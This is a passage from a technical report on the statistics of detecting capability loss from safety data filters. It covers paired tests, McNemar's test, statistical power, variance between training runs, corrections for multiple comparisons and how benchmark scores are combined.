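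There is even less evidence on how model size affects the loss. Wu and colleagues tested four models ranging from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the capability loss showed no trend with size when GPT-4o was the judge. But the models came from different families, so they differed in more than size.

Both Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also tested models with around 70 billion parameters, but published only safety results for them. Compared with random removal, Li and colleagues' LARF lowered the attack success rate after training on PubMedQA from 56.5% to 55.75% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 26.25% to 20.25% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues' DataShield, also compared with random removal, lowered the rate on HEx-PHI after training on Dolly from 52.1% to 32.7% for the Llama model and from 19.3% to 9.8% for the Qwen model.

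Rathi and Radford found that filtering pretraining data removed medical ability more effectively as their models grew. They intended to remove that ability, and a larger loss in medicine doesn't necessarily mean a larger unwanted loss in biology. To measure how unwanted losses change with model size, researchers need a filtered and an unfiltered model at each size, as in Maiwald and colleagues' October 2026 study of protein language models. None of the fine-tuning experiments described here combines that design with capability tests.

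### Why a pretraining result need not carry over to fine-tuning

Pretraining filters and fine-tuning filters remove different kinds of material. Filtering weapons-related text out of pretraining data could make a model worse at neighbouring subjects. LARF and similar fine-tuning filters could instead make it worse at a type of task, such as giving advice, and a set of subject exams could miss that loss.

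The results so far loosely fit this picture. Compared with removing data at random, LARF showed no clear loss on code, short medical answers and mathematics. When a judge compared open-ended answers, LARF lost about two points relative to training on all the data, but only 0.3 points relative to random removal.

Fine-tuning filters also tend to remove a larger share of a much smaller dataset. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents from a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, where most ordinary facts are repeated in many other documents. A typical fine-tuning filter removes 20% of perhaps 10,000 examples. Suppose only three of those examples explain how a company handles a rare type of refund. If the developer removes 20% of the data at random, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if all three are long, itemised explanations,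 a filter that tends to remove such answers might easily remove them all. The model would then have no example of the procedure, but its average score would hardly change.

In another respect, fine-tuning filters pose less risk to capability than pretraining filters. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so a fine-tuning filter mainly puts at risk what fine-tuning would have added. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, that was an 18-point lead on SlimOrca, which the filter could have reduced.

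Chen and colleagues found no significant loss, but that result also depends on their replacing the removed documents, which a company fine-tuning on its own data may be unable to do. That company's filtered model is more fairly compared with published results for models trained on fewer examples, without replacements. Those models lost about 1.7 points on SlimOrca in Wu and colleagues' experiment and gained as much as 5 points in Shen and colleagues'.

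## Is a difference of one or two points larger than the noise?

Whether a difference of one or two points is larger than the noise depends on the number of questions and on how often the two models disagree. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the three-problem gap on HumanEval is too small to distinguish from noise because the test is so short. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, a one-point loss would usually be larger than the noise.

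The calculations here compare two finished models on one benchmark. A significant difference means one of these two models is probably better at the skill. It doesn't prove that the filter caused the difference, because a model trained with another random seed might have scored differently.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of equally suitable questions. The standard error measures how much a model's score would typically vary between such samples.

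Each answer scores 1 or 0. If a model would get a share p of all the possible questions right, the variance of a single score is the average squared distance from p:

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error of a score = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that solves 87 of HumanEval's 164 problems scores 53%, with a standard error of 3.9 points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true score about 95% of the time, so this model's true score could plausibly be from 45% to 61%. On MMLU, the standard error of a score near 50% is 0.4 points.

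A difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If each model had answered its own random set of questions, the two variances would add up:

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Here SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so the models would have to differ by 1.96 × 5.5, or about 11 points.

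### Why it helps to use the same questions

Developers normally give both models the same questions, which makes a paired comparison possible. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels out in the difference. The unpaired formula doesn't account for this, so it overestimates the noise.

The paired calculation starts by sorting the questions into four groups:

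| | Filtered model right | Filtered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control right | both right | b |
| Control wrong | c | both wrong |

The letters b and c are the numbers of questions that only one model gets right. They determine both the loss and the disagreement rate, which is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right:

loss = (b − c) ÷ n

disagreement rate d = (b + c) ÷ n

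On each question, the control's score minus the filtered model's score is 1, −1 or 0. The average of the squared differences is d, so the variance is d minus the square of the loss. For small losses that square is negligible:

paired standard error = √((d − loss²) ÷ n) ≈ √(d ÷ n)

If two models each score 50% and make unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on half the questions, and this formula would give a standard error of 5.5 points on HumanEval, as before. If they disagree on only 10%, the standard error is 2.5 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the same example of 50% accuracy and 10% disagreement in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* and point out that the unpaired formula overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

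The benefit is smaller for models that have less in common. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open models of similar size on four benchmarks, which made 40 pairs. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed to detect a given difference by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. Seven of the pairs were within two points of each other, and even with pairing, none of the four benchmarks had enough questions to reliably detect a gap of the size observed in any of them.

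### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, each question has a success rate, the share of many attempts that would be correct. The total variance of a single score is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of the success rates between questions + average variance of the answers to one question

The first part produces question-sampling noise and the second produces answer-sampling noise. If the developer collects K answers to each question and averages their scores, the second part shrinks to 1/K of its size. The first part stays the same, because asking the same questions again doesn't show how the model would have done on different ones.

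Miller gives an example in which a model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Differences between questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance, and randomness in the answers contributes 1/6. Averaging two answers per question reduces the total by a third and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Averaging over repeated attempts at each question is more effective in a paired comparison. Pairing cancels much of the question-sampling noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. It doesn't cancel answer-sampling noise, because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the variation in the other's. Most of the remaining noise may therefore be answer-sampling noise, which averaging reduces.

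*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the combined effect for typical pairs of models scoring around 50% on HumanEval.

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

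With both improvements, a gap of three to seven problems can be significant. Averaging makes HumanEval much more useful, but a one-point loss would still usually go unnoticed.

The gain from averaging may be larger when two models come from the same starting point, as a filtered model and its control do. In one example, Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 paired standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. The question-sampling noise in this comparison was about a sixth of the answer-sampling noise.

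Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes the noise from sampling answers, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise because it can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. The variance between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4, while the total variance stays the same. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Most of the noise came from the questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, with about the same total.

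For multiple-choice tests that need no written reasoning, the developer can use the probability that the model gives to the correct option as the score. This removes the noise from sampling answers without having to run the test repeatedly.

A developer who collects repeated answers must average them for each question before running a significance test. Kübler and colleagues give the example of a model that gives the same answers every time. Repeating the benchmark ten times adds no information, but a test that counts each repeat as a new question would treat the result as much stronger evidence, and with enough repeats any difference would seem significant.

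Averaged scores are fractions, so tests designed for right-or-wrong answers no longer fit. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each question's score difference many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. Rounding the fractions back to right or wrong discards information. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they compared a Llama model with a compressed copy, scoring answers by how closely they matched reference answers. The original scored 59.22% and the copy 58.21%. The permutation test gave a probability of 0.0014 for a drop this large if there were no real loss. When they first rounded each score to 0 or 1, the probability was 0.047.

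### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. But many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which contains the same 250 math problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

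In a paired comparison, what matters is whether the differences between the models cluster. The number of questions needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

Even a weak correlation within groups has a large effect when the groups are big. Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's questions into their 14 subjects, with about 859 questions each. For two models 6.6 points apart, the correlation was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5. Because the gap came mostly from certain subjects, detecting it would take 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains, rather than the 432 needed if the questions were independent.

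A filter that lowers performance on one type of task would produce the same pattern. The correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent many others the developer might have tested, but too cautious if the developer cares about these subjects specifically. In that case, it would be better to report the loss in each one.

### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that a comparison of two percentages measured on the same cases depends only on the cases where the two results differ. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. If the models are equally able, each question that only one gets right is as likely to favour one model as the other.

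Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of the test to look for losses. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this unfavourable to the altered model if the two models are equally good:

p-value = probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin

A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant evidence of a loss. "One-sided" means that the test checks only for losses, so a smaller drop can reach significance than in a test for differences in either direction. A one-sided test is reasonable for checking a filter if the developer chooses it before seeing the scores. "Exact" means that the probability comes from counting the possible outcomes of the tosses instead of from a bell curve, which is only approximate for small numbers. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that switches to the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

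When two models are compared on the same questions, the direction of their disagreements matters more than the number. Kübler and colleagues tested two altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One version stored the model's parameters and intermediate results less precisely. It failed on 1,095 questions that the original got right and succeeded on 1,106 that the original got wrong. The other version stored and processed only the attention data (what the model keeps about earlier tokens) less precisely, and the corresponding counts were 1,241 and 1,042. Both versions disagreed with the original on about 9% of the questions, but only the second scored lower, by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

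Questions on which the two models agree don't affect the comparison, so a developer can save computation by leaving out those on which the models are unlikely to differ. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and found that its result never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. The other questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 on which the original and a heavily compressed copy disagreed. This shortcut is riskier for testing a filter. A model might solve a type of problem every time because of examples that the filter removes, and the shortcut would drop those problems from the test.

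### Three problems out of 164

In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 solved 84 HumanEval problems (51.22%) with Bi-Anchoring and 87 (53.05%) with random removal. The published scores don't show how many problems were solved by only one of the two models. Suppose there were 15, about 9% of the test. The random-removal model must then have solved nine of them and the Bi-Anchoring model six. A fair coin gives at least nine heads in 15 tosses with a probability of 0.30, so this result would be unremarkable even if the two models were equally good. A split of 11 to 4 would still not be significant, with a p-value of 0.059. Significance would require a split of 12 to 3, which is a gap of nine problems, or 5.5 points.

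The assumption of 15 disagreements hardly affects the conclusion. The evidence for a real loss would be strongest if the models disagreed on just three problems and the control won them all, but the probability of that happening by chance is still 0.125. No three-problem gap can therefore be significant on this test. The smallest gap that can be significant is five problems, or 3.0 points, and only if the control wins every disagreement. Wu and colleagues reported HumanEval gains of at most 1.8 points for their version of DataShield, so none of these gains could be significant on its own if each score came from one answer per problem.

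The control's 87 is also an average over three models, each trained on data with a different random subset removed. A proper analysis would compare the filtered model with each control separately, because no single pair of models produced the 87-to-84 result.

LARF tied with the control at 87 problems, but that doesn't show that it preserved programming ability. If the two models disagreed on about 9% of the problems, the standard error of the difference was 2.4 points, so a true loss of three or four points could still have produced a tie. Models with equal scores can also differ in which questions they get right, as they did in 128 of the 145 exact ties Singh found between compressed models and their originals.

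### How often a test would detect a real loss

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a loss of a given size. Kübler and colleagues give a formula that works well when there are many disagreements:

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − loss × √(n ÷ d))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and 1.645 is the one-sided cutoff for a p-value of 0.05. The loss and the disagreement rate are proportions, so one point is 0.01.

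On MMLU, Singh's median disagreement rate between a compressed model and its original was 14%. At that rate, the two models would disagree on about 1,966 of the 14,042 questions, and a one-point loss would typically split those disagreements 1,053 to 913. The term loss × √(n ÷ d) is 0.01 × √(14,042 ÷ 0.14), or 3.17, so the paired test's power to detect the loss is 1 − Φ(−1.52), or about 94%. An unpaired test would detect it only about half the time for models near 50% accuracy.

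Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models but could not use paired tests, because only the averages were available. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of these might have been significant in a paired test.

O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. MMLU has enough questions that this drop is 2.9 standard errors even by the unpaired formula, and more than five by the paired formula if exactly one of the two models was right on 14% of the questions. The choice of questions therefore probably doesn't explain the drop, though variation between training runs still could.

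A real difference is much harder to detect on HumanEval. With 15 disagreements, a filter that truly made the model solve three fewer problems would produce a significant result only about 9% of the time. The formula gives 19%, but it is unreliable with so few disagreements. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, includes similar calculations for a two-sided test. With 12 disagreements, a test has 80% power only if the less able model loses 87% of them on average. If it loses 75%, the test needs about 30 disagreements to reach the same power.

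Setting the power to 80% and rearranging the formula gives the smallest loss that a benchmark can reliably detect:

smallest detectable loss = 2.49 × √(d ÷ n)

The table applies this to several benchmarks at three disagreement rates. The HumanEval figures are rough.

| Benchmark | Questions | Detectable loss at 5% disagreement (points) | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
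| IFEval | 541 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

These losses are larger than the smallest statistically significant loss because, when the true loss is exactly at the significance threshold, noise makes the measured loss fall below it half the time. A developer needs four times as many questions to halve the detectable loss.

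The disagreement rate can matter as much as the number of questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes two video question-answering methods that disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, split 18 to 17. At that rate, a two-sided test can reliably detect only gaps of at least 8.3 points. Other comparisons on the same number of questions had disagreement rates of 2.5% to 7.5%, which lowers the smallest detectable gap to between 3 and 5.5 points.

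A large enough suite can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues tested the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 20,282 questions pooled from five benchmarks. Less precise attention data lowered the score by 0.29 points, with a split of 453 to 395 and a p-value of 0.025. By the formula, a true loss of that size would reach significance only about 64% of the time, so they were somewhat lucky to find it. They also tested more than a dozen altered models, so a single p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it would be alone. But the same alteration had clearly harmed the smaller Llama model, so the loss is probably real.

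### How much would two fine-tuned models disagree?

Many of these disagreement rates come from comparing models with their compressed copies, the case for which Kübler and colleagues and Singh developed their tests. A compressed copy stores the original's parameters less precisely and is meant to reproduce its answers. A filtered model and its control also start from the same parameters, but they then train for hundreds of steps on different examples, often in a different order, and each step can move them further apart. They may differ on questions that the starting model could barely answer. They may also format their answers differently, which affects whether a scoring program accepts them.

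Some evidence suggests that further training increases disagreement. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, models whose numbers were stored less precisely disagreed with their originals on 3% to 13% of the questions, excluding one model apparently affected by a software bug. A model that was retrained after some of its parameters were removed disagreed with its original on 21%, though the missing parameters may account for much of that.

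Wang's rule of thumb implies that two models with similar scores disagree on roughly p(1 − p) of problems, or 25% at 50% accuracy. This is half the rate expected if their mistakes were unrelated, which agrees well with the 2.15-fold reduction that Kotawala measured. At a 25% rate, the models would disagree on about 41 HumanEval problems. For the difference to be significant, one model would have to solve 27 of those and the other 14, a gap of 7.9 points.

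Fine-tuned models don't always disagree this much. The five best fine-tuned systems in *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual test of how systems route requests, disagreed on only 3.6% of the questions on average. The largest gap between their scores was 2.8 points, smaller than the 3.6 points the test can reliably detect with 322 questions and a stricter significance level of 1%. The disagreement rate also depends on the scores. Two models that each get 95% right can disagree on at most 10% of the questions, however they were trained. Light training, like that in Li and colleagues' experiment, should also keep disagreement low.

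A published difference can be significant at one plausible disagreement rate and not at another. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Phi-3-medium scored 76.1% on GSM8K with their filter and 74.2% after random removal. If the two models disagreed on 7.7% of the problems, Singh's median for compressed models on this test, the 1.9-point gain is 2.5 standard errors and significant. If they disagreed on 19%, the estimate from Wang's rule, it is 1.6 standard errors and not significant by the usual two-sided standard. The developer can find the actual rate from the answers already collected by counting the problems that only one model solved.

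## How should repeated training runs and many benchmarks be combined?

McNemar's test compares two finished models, but a developer deciding whether to use a filter needs to know whether models trained with it tend to be worse. Finding out requires several training runs with the filter and several without.

Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs would have a p-value below 0.05. The share was higher than 5% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and lower on HellaSwag.

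A random seed can produce a statistically significant result because it affects many answers at once, while the paired test treats each disagreement as independent. If an unlucky run produces a model that often omits its final answer, the model may fail hundreds of questions, and the test will count these failures as separate evidence even though they have the same cause.

### How much scores vary between runs

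In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs with the same data and settings but different seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The weakest model omitted the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Every effect of data or training method they had interpreted was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs, and they had to discard five conclusions.

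They also ran a comparison similar to a filter test. A model trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning scored 69.5%, and one trained on the same number of random examples scored 69.0%. With that much variation between runs, a half-point gap is no evidence that the selection helped.

Most measured spreads between runs are much smaller. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on ordinary web text. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports figures for a small Gemma model trained on its own output. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The table gives the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

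| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Gemma 4 E2B, self-trained | 7B models, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| HellaSwag | – | – | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| GPQA Diamond | – | – | 1.0 | – |
| PIQA | – | – | – | 0.41 |
| BBH | – | – | – | 0.87 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | – |
| HumanEval | – | – | – | 1.11 |

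Scores on small benchmarks tend to vary more between runs, partly because each question counts for more. The spread also depends on the training, and on GSM8K it ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 points. The Qwen3 models trained on only 200 stretches of text, which may explain why their scores varied so little between runs. The pretrained models scored only 4% on GSM8K and close to chance on MMLU, so their spreads on those tests may not apply to better models.

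There is less evidence on open-ended answers, which a fine-tuning filter seems most likely to harm. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.4 points over three seeds on medical answers graded against a rubric, and a wider spread on HealthBench, another medical test.

The figures for fine-tuned models are very uncertain because each comes from three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, the true value for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, estimated at 0.21 points, could be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.3. Three runs can also easily miss an occasional bad run. The standard error of 7.4 points in Reddy and colleagues' IFEval results implies a standard deviation of almost 13 points between runs.

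Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* that individual answers also vary between training runs. A developer looking for a lost skill in a filtered model's wrong answers should therefore focus on questions that most filtered runs get wrong and most control runs get right.

### How many runs are enough?

The versions of a recipe in an experiment, such as training with and without the filter, are called arms. With k runs in each arm and a standard deviation of s between runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

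standard error = s × √(2 ÷ k)

If s is 0.5 points and each arm has three runs, the standard error is 0.5 × √(2 ÷ 3), or 0.41 points. Because the developer estimates s from only six runs, the multiplier is 2.78, from Student's t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96. Only differences above about 1.1 points are therefore significant. The next table gives the results for other numbers of runs.

| Runs per arm | Standard error (points) | Multiplier | Smallest significant difference (points) |
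|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.30 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 2.78 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 2.31 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.10 | 0.5 |

The third run helps most because it halves the smallest significant difference. All the thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation, s. With an s of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect, and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect. More runs don't reduce the noise from sampling questions.

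Putting all the extra runs in one arm is inefficient. Li and colleagues compared their filtered models with averages over three random-removal controls. If each comparison had only one filtered model, the standard error is s × √(1 + 1/3), or 0.58 points when s is 0.5. Because s can be estimated only from the three controls, the multiplier is 4.30 and the threshold is 2.5 points. LARF's differences were all well below that.

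Each control run should use a new seed and remove a new random subset of the data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the choice of data sample caused more variation than any other source it examined. Because their data changes between runs, the controls may vary more than the filtered models, whose data stays the same. Welch's t-test allows for this by using each group's own standard deviation.

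Some researchers use the same seeds in both arms and compare the runs in pairs. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with three seeds, as does *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to design teams of cooperating agents. Pairing helps only if seeds that score above average in one arm usually do so in the other. That is doubtful when the arms have different data, because the same seed then produces a different sequence of examples. With three pairs, the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing helps only if it cuts the standard error by more than a third. Winning with all three seeds isn't strong evidence on its own, since a given arm will do so one time in eight when the arms are equally good.

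Training logs don't seem to be a substitute for more runs. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained image classifiers 450 times and used the loss on held-out images early in training to explain some of the variation in final accuracy. With 50 runs per arm, this narrowed the margin of error in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 9%. With ten runs per arm, it widened the margin in all nine.

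### When only one run is affordable

A developer who can pretrain only one model per arm can't measure the variation between runs, so the standard deviation has to come from other experiments. If that standard deviation is s, the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s, to be significant at the 5% level. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses this rule for speech models, with a standard deviation estimated from six runs, and warns that the resulting thresholds are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

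The score drops from O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining filter can be roughly checked against the variation between seeds. Madaan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.57 points on MMLU, which gives a threshold of 1.6 points. The strict filter's drop of 1.7 points is slightly more than different seeds would usually cause. On PIQA, the drop of 0.7 points is below the threshold of 1.1. The MMLU loss may therefore be real, but the standard deviation comes from models that scored close to chance on that test.

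Another option is to measure how much the score changes between the final checkpoints of a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the final checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² = 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order). Checking the final checkpoints therefore identifies the noisy benchmarks without extra training, and averaging their scores removes some of the noise.

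But a high correlation doesn't mean the two kinds of variation are equally large. Checkpoints from one run also share any chance advantage or disadvantage of that run. In fine-tuning, the learning rate often falls almost to zero, so the last checkpoints may be nearly identical and make the noise look far too small. Repeating the run is therefore better for fine-tuning.

### More tests mean more false alarms

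If a filter does no damage, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of reporting a loss. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Results on real benchmarks are not fully independent, since the same models are tested on all of them and some benchmarks cover the same skills. This makes the chance of at least one false alarm somewhat lower than 64%, but it also makes false alarms more likely to occur together.

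Picking the largest difference causes the same problem. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on six pairs of mathematical skills and tested whether the order within each pair mattered. The largest effect was 6.2 points, above the 5.4 points they calculated they could reliably detect with three runs per arm. When they repeated the experiment twice, they got effects of 1.0 and −1.5 points.

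Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, even if the tests are related. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten benchmarks, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure. Suppose the three smallest are 0.003, 0.0054 and 0.02. The first two are below their thresholds of 0.005 and 0.0056, but the third is above its threshold of 0.00625. Without the correction, all three would have counted as losses because each is below 0.05.

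The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the developer made, including any left out of the report. Chandrahas, for example, corrected his eight MMLU gaps for all 36 possible pairs of models. Li and colleagues tested three filters on three models with three benchmarks each, which makes 27 comparisons.

A stricter threshold also makes real losses easier to miss. For ten benchmarks, Holm's first threshold raises the smallest reliably detectable loss by about 37%. On IFEval, when the models disagree on 10% of the questions, that loss rises from 3.4 to 4.7 points. The stricter threshold favors a developer who hopes to report no loss, and who could make it stricter still by adding irrelevant benchmarks. It is better to publish the uncorrected p-values as well, and to repeat any suspicious comparison with newly trained models.

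### Three ways to combine the tests

Kübler and colleagues propose three methods for deciding whether a model has become worse on at least one benchmark in a suite.

The pooled test adds up the disagreements from all the benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once. It is the most sensitive of the three when a loss is spread across the suite, but gains on one benchmark can cancel losses on another.

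The max drop test identifies the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss. It calculates (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) for each benchmark, where b and c are the numbers of losses and gains, as in McNemar's test, and uses the highest value. It then simulates coin tosses for the whole suite many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a maximum at least as high. The test works best when the damage is confined to one benchmark.

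Fisher's method combines the p-values from separate tests:

combined statistic = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Fisher's method combines p-values by summing their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. For T independent tests of equally good models, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.10, none of them significant alone, give a combined p-value of 0.03. In Kübler and colleagues' simulations, Fisher's method was never the most sensitive but did reasonably well with both kinds of loss.

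Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B include an example of each kind. Storing the attention data less precisely lowered the scores on the three largest benchmarks, and the pooled test gave the smallest p-value (0.00002, against 0.0009 for max drop and 0.0004 for Fisher's method). Storing only the model's weights less precisely produced 577 losses and 549 gains across the whole suite, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But GPQA had 17 losses and four gains, and both max drop and Fisher's method gave a p-value of about 0.01. With so many altered models tested, the GPQA result could still be a false alarm.

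Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three tests is significant at 5%. The chance of a false alarm could then be as high as 15%, though it was lower in their simulations.

These methods still compare only two finished models. A developer with several runs should calculate one summary score per run, such as the average over all benchmarks, and then compare the two arms' scores with a t-test. Using one score per run accounts for seeds that affect several benchmarks at once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos' weakest run, for example, did worse at both logic and following the answer format.

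### What an average hides

A five-point loss on one of ten benchmarks lowers their average by half a point. Suppose benchmark scores vary independently between runs, each with a standard deviation of one point, and each arm has three runs. The loss is then clear on the damaged benchmark, at about six standard errors, but the drop in the average is only 1.9 standard errors, which is not significant. The average would also fall by half a point if every benchmark lost half a point, so readers can't tell from the average alone whether one benchmark fell a lot or all of them fell slightly.

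The choice of average can reverse the conclusion. Kübler and colleagues removed some of a model's parameters and retrained it. Its score fell from 19.0% to 12.7% on a set of hard MATH problems and from 32.9% to 29.4% on MMLU-Pro, but rose by eight points on MuSR and five on IFEval. The plain average over six benchmarks rose by 0.4 points, while the average weighted by number of questions fell by 2.6 points.

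| Summary | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | How much does the score change on a typical benchmark? | Small, noisy benchmarks count as much as large ones |
| Average weighted by questions | How many more questions does the model get wrong in total? | The largest benchmark dominates |
| Worst drop | How bad is the largest loss on any benchmark? | Picking the largest drop exaggerates it |
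| Separate results by distance from the target | Is the loss concentrated near what the filter removed? | Each group has fewer questions |

The plain average can be noisy. If two models disagree on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.27 points on MMLU and 2.5 on HumanEval. The plain average of the two differences has a standard error of 1.2 points, more than four times that of MMLU alone. Wang instead recommends dividing each difference by its standard error before combining them, so that a noisy benchmark can't outweigh a precise one. This detects a loss better, but the result no longer gives the size of the loss in points.

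Weighting each benchmark by its number of questions reduces the noise, but it means that benchmarks are weighted by size rather than by importance. MMLU-Pro has 48% of the questions in Kübler and colleagues' suite and IFEval, which tests instruction following, has 2%, so a ten-point drop on IFEval would lower the weighted average by only 0.2 points.

For a safety data filter, separate results by distance are the most informative. Grouping the benchmarks also makes Holm's correction less strict. With three groups and one test per group, the first threshold is 0.017, compared with 0.0025 for 20 separate benchmarks. The developer should fix the groups before seeing any scores. Otherwise they could easily put a damaged benchmark in a group where the other scores hide its loss.

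*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model, also groups benchmarks by skill. It moves a benchmark out of the average if that benchmark's noise dominates the total, and drops those too noisy to guide decisions. A developer testing a filter should still report noisy benchmarks separately, because a small, noisy benchmark may be the only one that tests the skill the filter damaged.

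## When is it justified to say that nothing was lost?

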